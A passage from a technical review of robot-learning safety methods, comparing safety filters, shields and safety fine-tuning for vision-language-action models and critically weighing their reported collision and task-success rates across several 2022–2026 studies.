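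The filter's predictions also become wrong if the physics changes, as happened to UNISafe on the slippery patch, or if a new kind of hazard appears. A filter that learned to keep a gripper away from vases will not protect a hand near the robot, even if the task policy has adapted well to the hand. In these cases the filter needs new data or at least a way to detect its own errors.

The task policy can stay frozen if the corrections are small and rarely interfere with the task, as they were for most objects in the ResSafe experiments. If the filter often blocks the policy's usual route, the policy has to learn another one, and FAITH's results suggest that it can do so while the filter stays fixed. Keeping the filter fixed suits a real robot better, because the filter's dangerous training data has to be collected only once and every later task policy can practise with the filter in place.

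### Taking the filter away

A policy trained with a filter may depend on it. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents trained for 270,000 episodes with or without a shield, and each then played 1,000 games without one. The agent trained without a shield did best in these games, but all the agents performed about equally well when they were tested with a shield.

Some of the shielded agents received a penalty of 100 for every blocked action, but even they learned to avoid danger less well. The researchers suggest that the penalty came too early, at actions that might lead to a violation later, so the agent couldn't easily connect it with the danger. The penalty's fixed size may also have been a problem, since according to Markgraf and colleagues, penalties that grow with the size of the correction often work better than constant ones.

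*CBF-RL* (2025) shows that a policy trained with a safety filter can later run without it. The method filters actions during training and also adds a safety term to the reward, so the policy gets a higher reward when the actions it proposes are safe. After training, a real Unitree G1 humanoid avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with no filter running. The extra reward in Wang and colleagues' work, described above, achieved part of the same result.

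Another option is to remove the filter gradually. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) found that agents came to rely on a shield too heavily to cope when it was suddenly removed. It proposes applying the shield with a probability that falls over time, so that the agent experiences the bad results of its unsafe actions and can learn from them. This is acceptable where mistakes do little harm, and the paper recommends it for shields that are stricter than necessary. For an arm next to a real vase, it would allow the collisions that the filter was meant to prevent.

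## Separate safety components for large pre-trained robot models

If a task policy's usual route is often blocked, the policy has to learn another one. This is difficult for vision-language-action models, large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Developers train them mainly to copy demonstrations, and users typically run them with their weights frozen.

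Large pre-trained robot models are difficult to retrain. Liu, Mai and colleagues (2026) note in *HiL-ResRL* that methods which train the whole model on a real robot need a lot of computation and are often tied to one architecture. Many of these models also generate an action by starting from random numbers and refining them over several steps, so they do not directly output the action's probability, which ordinary policy gradient methods such as PPO need. One model also does many tasks for many users, so a bottle that it should pick up in one kitchen may be one it should avoid in another. With a separate safety component, developers could change the safety rule without retraining the model.

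*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* gives two examples in which the simpler approach of writing the rule into the instruction failed with π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model. In one, the robot was told not to hit or grasp any object, but it still reached for a bowl and repeatedly hit a box on the way. The researchers suspect that π0.5's training data contained no such rules.

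### How often current models break safety rules

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, measured this in 200 simulated household tasks, such as taking a dish from a crowded table without toppling anything, or closing a jar before lifting it. Each task has a formal safety rule, and a program checks for violations at every step without intervening. An episode can therefore succeed at the task and still count as unsafe.

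Three models tested without further training broke the rules in only 17% to 22% of episodes, but they almost never completed a task, and in many episodes they touched nothing. When they touched an object that mattered to the task, they broke a rule 30% to 54% of the time.

Peng and colleagues then fine-tuned four models on 40 safe demonstrations per task. The fine-tuned models completed between 7.5% and 29.8% of tasks safely, and between 6% and 21% of their successful episodes broke a rule. π0.5 touched a relevant object in 84% of episodes, up from 41%, and broke a rule in 21% of those episodes, down from 54%. Its overall violation rate, the product of these two rates, fell from about 22% to 18%. The overall rate rose for the other two models with results from before and after fine-tuning, because they touched objects far more often.

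Adding more demonstrations of the same kind did not close the gap. When the instruction stated the safety rule during fine-tuning, all three models scored higher on the jar tasks, but two scored lower on the stacking tasks. These rates show that safe demonstrations alone did not make the models safe, but they do not predict how often a robot would break something in an ordinary kitchen, because the benchmark's tasks create many opportunities for violations.

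### A filter that takes its rule as text

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* adds a written rule to the inputs of a latent safety filter like those of Nakamura and colleagues. The filter receives a rule such as "avoid the milk box", images from two cameras, and the gripper's position. The frozen image and language encoder of π0.5 turns these inputs into 968 lists of 2,048 numbers, and the filter uses their average. Its critic estimates the reachability value described earlier. Because the rule is an input, the same movement towards a milk box can be unsafe under one rule and acceptable under another.

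The filter was trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, which supplied the true distance to the named object as the safety margin. The training settings imply about 500,000 steps, or seven hours of motion at 20 steps a second, and each filter took three to five days to train on one graphics processor. When the critic scores a proposed action too low, the filter samples other actions and executes the nearest acceptable one. If it finds none, it executes the safety policy's action.

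Although the filter uses part of π0.5, the researchers did not test it on π0.5's actions. The task policies were hand-written controllers that ignored the rule. In two tasks, the robot had to move a block or wipe up dirt without hitting one or two named objects. In the stacking tasks, the rule named the block to pick up next, and the controller always reached for the nearest one, which at the start was always wrong. The table gives results without and then with the filter in 50 scenes per task:

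| Task | Rule followed | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a block | 24% → 54% | 100% → 40% |
| Wiping up dirt | 16% → 28% | 62% → 6% |
| Stacking three blocks | 0% → 80% | 0% → 52% |
| Stacking four blocks | 0% → 64% | 0% → 0% |

The stacking results, which look best, measure whether the robot picks the right block more than whether it avoids harm. In the two tasks with real obstacles, the filter prevented some collisions but greatly reduced task performance. The controllers followed a fixed plan, so the arm often jittered in front of an obstacle without getting past it, much like the deadlock Wang and colleagues described.

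Poor vision explains only some of the collisions. When the filter was given exact object positions, the robot still hit a named object in 46% of the block-moving scenes, the same share as when the filter used cameras. In the wiping task, also with exact positions, the robot hit one in 48% of scenes with the shared filter and 18% with a separate filter for each object. Sharing one filter among rules therefore led to many more collisions in that task, although it helped in most of the stacking comparisons.

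### Rules about unfamiliar objects

A written rule is most useful if the filter also understands it for objects missing from its training. To test this, the researchers placed two objects in a scene and named only one in the rule. The controller drove the arm at the named object in one run and at the other object in a second run. A good filter would block the first movement and allow the second:

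| Task | Objects | Hit the named object | Touched the other object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block | Seen in training | 26% | 74% |
| Moving a block | New | 52% | 60% |
| Wiping up dirt | Seen in training | 38% | 56% |
| Wiping up dirt | New | 56% | 70% |

The filter clearly distinguished the two with familiar objects in the block-moving task, but the difference shrank from 48 percentage points to 8 with new objects. If these rates also come from 50 scenes each, chance could easily explain a difference of 8 points. The filter still stopped the arm in about half of the runs, but there is little evidence that it identified the object the rule referred to.

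The filter worked better with new colours. In the task with three blocks, the robot followed the right order in 82% of scenes with unfamiliar colours, about as often as with familiar ones. With four blocks, the rate was 64% for familiar colours and 44% for unfamiliar ones. The researchers also replaced blocks with cylinders. When two objects had the same colour and only the shape identified the target, the order was right in 62% of scenes. This is weak evidence that the filter could recognise shapes, because only two objects could be picked up first and a random choice would be right about half the time.

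### Finding someone to label the failures

The simulator could calculate the distance to a milk box, but spilling a drink or leaving a stack unstable is much harder to define with a formula. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, might supply the missing labels. To test this, the researchers recorded 5,000 trajectories of π0.5 acting without a filter in crowded scenes. At least one violation occurred in 88.6% of them, partly because the scenes had obstacles placed where the arm was likely to pass.

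The researchers gave eleven vision-language models 250 images that showed a failure and 250 that did not. The most accurate model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, was right 76% of the time but recognized only 56% of the failures. Several models classified nearly every image as safe. They therefore did not use these labels, or the 5,000 trajectories, to train the filter.

Judging whether a task succeeded seems easier than judging whether it was done safely. In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, pictures taken before and after each of 100 attempts at a task, and it judged every outcome correctly. This accuracy may not carry over to safety labels, because a finished task usually leaves a visible result, whereas a brief touch may leave none.

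### One filter for several robots

If a safety filter depended on the robot's body, each type of robot would need its own. The same gripper movement can make one robot's elbow hit a vase while another's stays well clear. *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trains a single filter for several two-armed robots.

The filter's input includes colour and depth images from three cameras, as well as the robot's joint angles, joint velocities and mechanical description. A frozen encoder from HoloBrain-0, another vision-language-action model, produces a list of numbers for each moving part of the robot. Tabbara and colleagues add the part's speed, and the network then weights parts of the scene by their distance and direction from that part. The critic scores every moving part and combines the scores so that the lowest counts most. Because the network processes a list of parts, it also works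 on robots with a different number of joints.

Training started with 20 recorded episodes per robot and task, including some collisions. The filter was then trained in simulation for two days, with new episodes in which it was usually active. When the critic's score for a proposed action is below zero, the safety policy takes over all the arm joints. The task policy, here an ordinary motion planner that has no information about the obstacle, keeps control of the gripper and replans from wherever the arm ends up.

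The tests used five robots and five tasks, with a drinks box standing in the robot's path. Tabbara and colleagues trained five filters, each on four robots, and tested each filter on the robot it had not seen. The table gives results without and then with the filter, over 250 episodes per robot:

| Robot left out of training | Episodes with a collision | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| ARX-X5 | 75% → 40% | 33% → 30% |
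| Aloha-AgileX | 66% → 44% | 24% → 4% |
| UR5-WSG | 61% → 48% | 37% → 39% |
| Franka-Panda | 66% → 60% | 40% → 45% |
| Piper | 52% → 56% | 27% → 29% |
| Average | 64% → 50% | 32% → 29% |

The filter carried over to most new robot bodies, but far from reliably. It made the Aloha robot safer mostly by stopping it from doing useful work. Even filters trained on that robot reduced its collisions to 13%, but its success rate fell to 2%. The Franka arms are the hardest test of transfer because they have seven joints each, while all the others have six.

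On unseen robots, filters trained on four robots had collisions in 49.8% of episodes, compared with 54.4% for filters trained on one. Results varied by about 8 points between filters, so this only weakly suggests that training on more robots helps. The evidence for the special treatment of distance and speed is also mixed. A version without either addition averaged collisions in 51.5% of episodes on unseen robots and completed more tasks. The full version had fewer collisions on the Franka arms (60% compared with 76%) and UR5-WSG (48% compared with 62%), but more on ARX-X5 (40% compared with 27%) and Piper (56% compared with 48%).

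The "unseen" robots were absent from the filter's training data, but HoloBrain-0 may have been trained on them. The obstacle was the same kind of box throughout, so *CrossSafe* tests new robots but not new hazards. The language-conditioned filter was tested on new rules but only one type of robot, and neither method has run on hardware.

### Training safety into the model

The alternative is to change the vision-language-action model itself. SafeVLA (2025) fine-tunes it with PPO and a Lagrange multiplier, the standard single-policy approach described at the start. Tayal and Nambi (2026) object in *ShieldVLA* that the multiplier penalizes risk throughout training, even where the robot is in no danger.

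Their own method learns a critic for the reachability value and uses it to choose what the model trains on:

- **If the critic considers the model's action safe,** the update uses only the task reward.
- **Otherwise,** the update moves the action in the direction that raises the critic's value and ignores the task reward.

The weight on the second update rises when episodes exceed a cost limit. Recovery RL assigns these two aims to separate networks, while ShieldVLA trains one network to pursue each aim in different situations. After training, the model runs on its own.

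The critic's labels come from a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B. It does not have to decide whether an image shows a failure. For the navigation tasks it answers five narrower questions with a score from 0 to 1, and a weighted sum gives the severity:

severity = 5 · closeness + 4 · heading towards an obstacle + 5 · contact + 2 · hidden obstacle + 3 · lack of room

Suppose a robot is heading straight for a chair, with scores of 0.8, 1, 0, 0 and 0.6. The severity is 4 + 4 + 0 + 0 + 1.8 = 9.8 out of 19. To decide what severity counts as unsafe, Tayal and Nambi fit a simple curve to one yes-or-no label per episode, which records whether anything unsafe happened. This needs much less labelling than judging every image, but it also labels the harmless start of an unsafe episode as unsafe.

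They compared the methods in five simulated tasks, with equal amounts of training and 200 test episodes each. An episode counts as a success only if the robot reaches its goal without a single violation. The cost is the total per episode and is not comparable between tasks. Each cell gives the results without safety training, then with SafeVLA, then with ShieldVLA:

| Task | Success | Safety cost |
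|---|---|---|
| Steering a car round obstacles | 8% → 22% → 32% | 45.7 → 2.7 → 1.3 |
| Driving a small robot through a room | 30% → 34% → 54% | 22.2 → 14.6 → 6.9 |
| Finding a place in a house | 45% → 59% → 68% | 13.2 → 1.8 → 1.4 |
| Fetching an object in a house | 15% → 34% → 49% | 14.1 → 9.0 → 5.5 |
| Reaching past an obstacle with an arm | 10% → 34% → 45% | 45.0 → 13.4 → 3.5 |

The car task used a small network instead of a vision-language-action model. Tayal and Nambi report that ShieldVLA cut the cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA, but the reductions in their results average about 47%. The average gain in success that they report, 13 percentage points, matches their results.

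Another variant tested on the room-driving task kept ShieldVLA's critic but used it as an ordinary penalty. Its safety cost was 7.8, not much above ShieldVLA's 6.9 and about half of SafeVLA's, but its success rate was only 33%. The critic therefore seems to account for most of the extra safety, while switching between the two updates seems to account for most of the extra success. This result fits the argument that a penalty applied everywhere makes a policy too cautious, although it comes from only one task.

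The detailed scores also made the model less overcautious. When the critic learned only from collisions, the cost in the room-driving task fell further, to 2.8, but the success rate also fell, to 31%. Results on the arm were similar. In the fetching task, however, the collision-only critic led to more successes and a higher cost.

Changing colours and lighting together raised SafeVLA's cost in the room-driving task from 14.6 to 22.7 and ShieldVLA's from 6.9 to 10.7, but ShieldVLA's cost fell in the task of finding a place in a house. These results all come from simulation, where the model could break rules while learning. The method also needs enough experience close to danger, which Tayal and Nambi list as a limitation where unsafe events are rare.

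### What each approach needs

A filter needs only the model's proposed actions, so it could protect a model whose owner does not release its parameters. In principle, a user can change the filter's rule by typing a new one. With ShieldVLA, a new kind of hazard or a new task model requires suitable questions for the vision-language model and another round of training. PPO also has to work with the model. The difficulty with other action generators does not arise in these tests because the household robot chooses among 20 fixed actions, for which a network can output probabilities.

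On the other hand, a safety rule trained into the policy adds no delay while the robot is acting. The language-conditioned filter takes about 220 milliseconds per decision when it compares sampled actions, but its robot acts every 50 milliseconds. Executing the safety policy's action directly takes 43 milliseconds but lowers task success somewhat. *CrossSafe* takes 73 milliseconds for a robot that acts every 40. The simulator can be paused until the filter finishes, which isn't possible with a moving arm.

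Neither approach can guarantee that violations will stay below a limit. Oh and colleagues' theorem that filtering need not reduce return requires a perfect filter, but these filters allowed collisions in around half of the episodes or more. ShieldVLA's fine-tuned models missed the goal or committed a violation in 32% to 68% of episodes.

No experiment compares fine-tuning and filters on the same model and tasks. So far, fine-tuning has raised both safety and success, while filters have usually improved safety but lowered success. The lower success may be due more to the task policies than to the filters, because fixed controllers cannot learn a route that the filter accepts. The S2C experiments found a large benefit from letting the task policy learn such a route. Fine-tuning currently looks like the better choice when there is one known hazard and the model's owner can retrain it. Filters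 are promising for changing rules and closed models, but the tests with new objects do not yet support relying on them in those cases.

### Residuals that improve only the task

Freezing a large model and training a small correction already works well on real robots, but usually for task performance. Fang and colleagues did this with π0.5 in a system called FIND. A small network proposes a correction of limited size, and a critic estimates the task value of the action with and without it. The robot executes the correction only if:

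task value with correction − task value without correction > threshold

If the corrected action has a value of 0.68, the model's original action has a value of 0.60, and the threshold is 0.05, the robot uses the correction. If the corrected action's value is only 0.62, the robot executes the original action.

This check protects only task success, although it resembles a safety filter. It would accept a correction that knocks over a vase if the correction made success more likely. ResSafe has the opposite limitation, because its reward ignores the task.

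Using FIND, a real robot arm practised eight tasks, such as opening a drawer and hanging a mug on a stand. Its average success rate rose from 55% to 71.9% over five runs, and the improvement was much smaller without the check. In one six-hour run of 456 episodes, a person had to rearrange the scene 30 times, 21 of them because the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position. Failure-Aware RL is designed to prevent this kind of failure, but FIND's training objective does not directly address it.

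HiL-ResRL relies on a human operator for safety. The frozen model proposes an action, and the robot normally adds a learned residual to it. When the operator moves a hand-held controller, their correction replaces the residual, and the learning algorithm stores the result as a good example. The operator can also end an episode before the robot damages anything.

Liu and colleagues tested this on a real arm with π0.5 and with a smaller model. Both started with success rates of 50% to 80% on three factory tasks and exceeded 90% after 40 to 90 minutes of training. In an hour of practicing plug insertion, the arm made 2 emergency stops with a person helping and 15 without. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if the stops were independent and equally likely in both sessions, but one session of each kind is too few to show how much the result varies. Also, only excessive forces and joint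 limits trigger emergency stops, so the counts leave out other safety problems.

This method requires an operator to watch the whole training session. After training, the residual policy acts without the operator and without any check on risk. The stored corrections could also serve as demonstrations for a recovery policy, which might then take over some of the monitoring, but Liu and colleagues did not try this.
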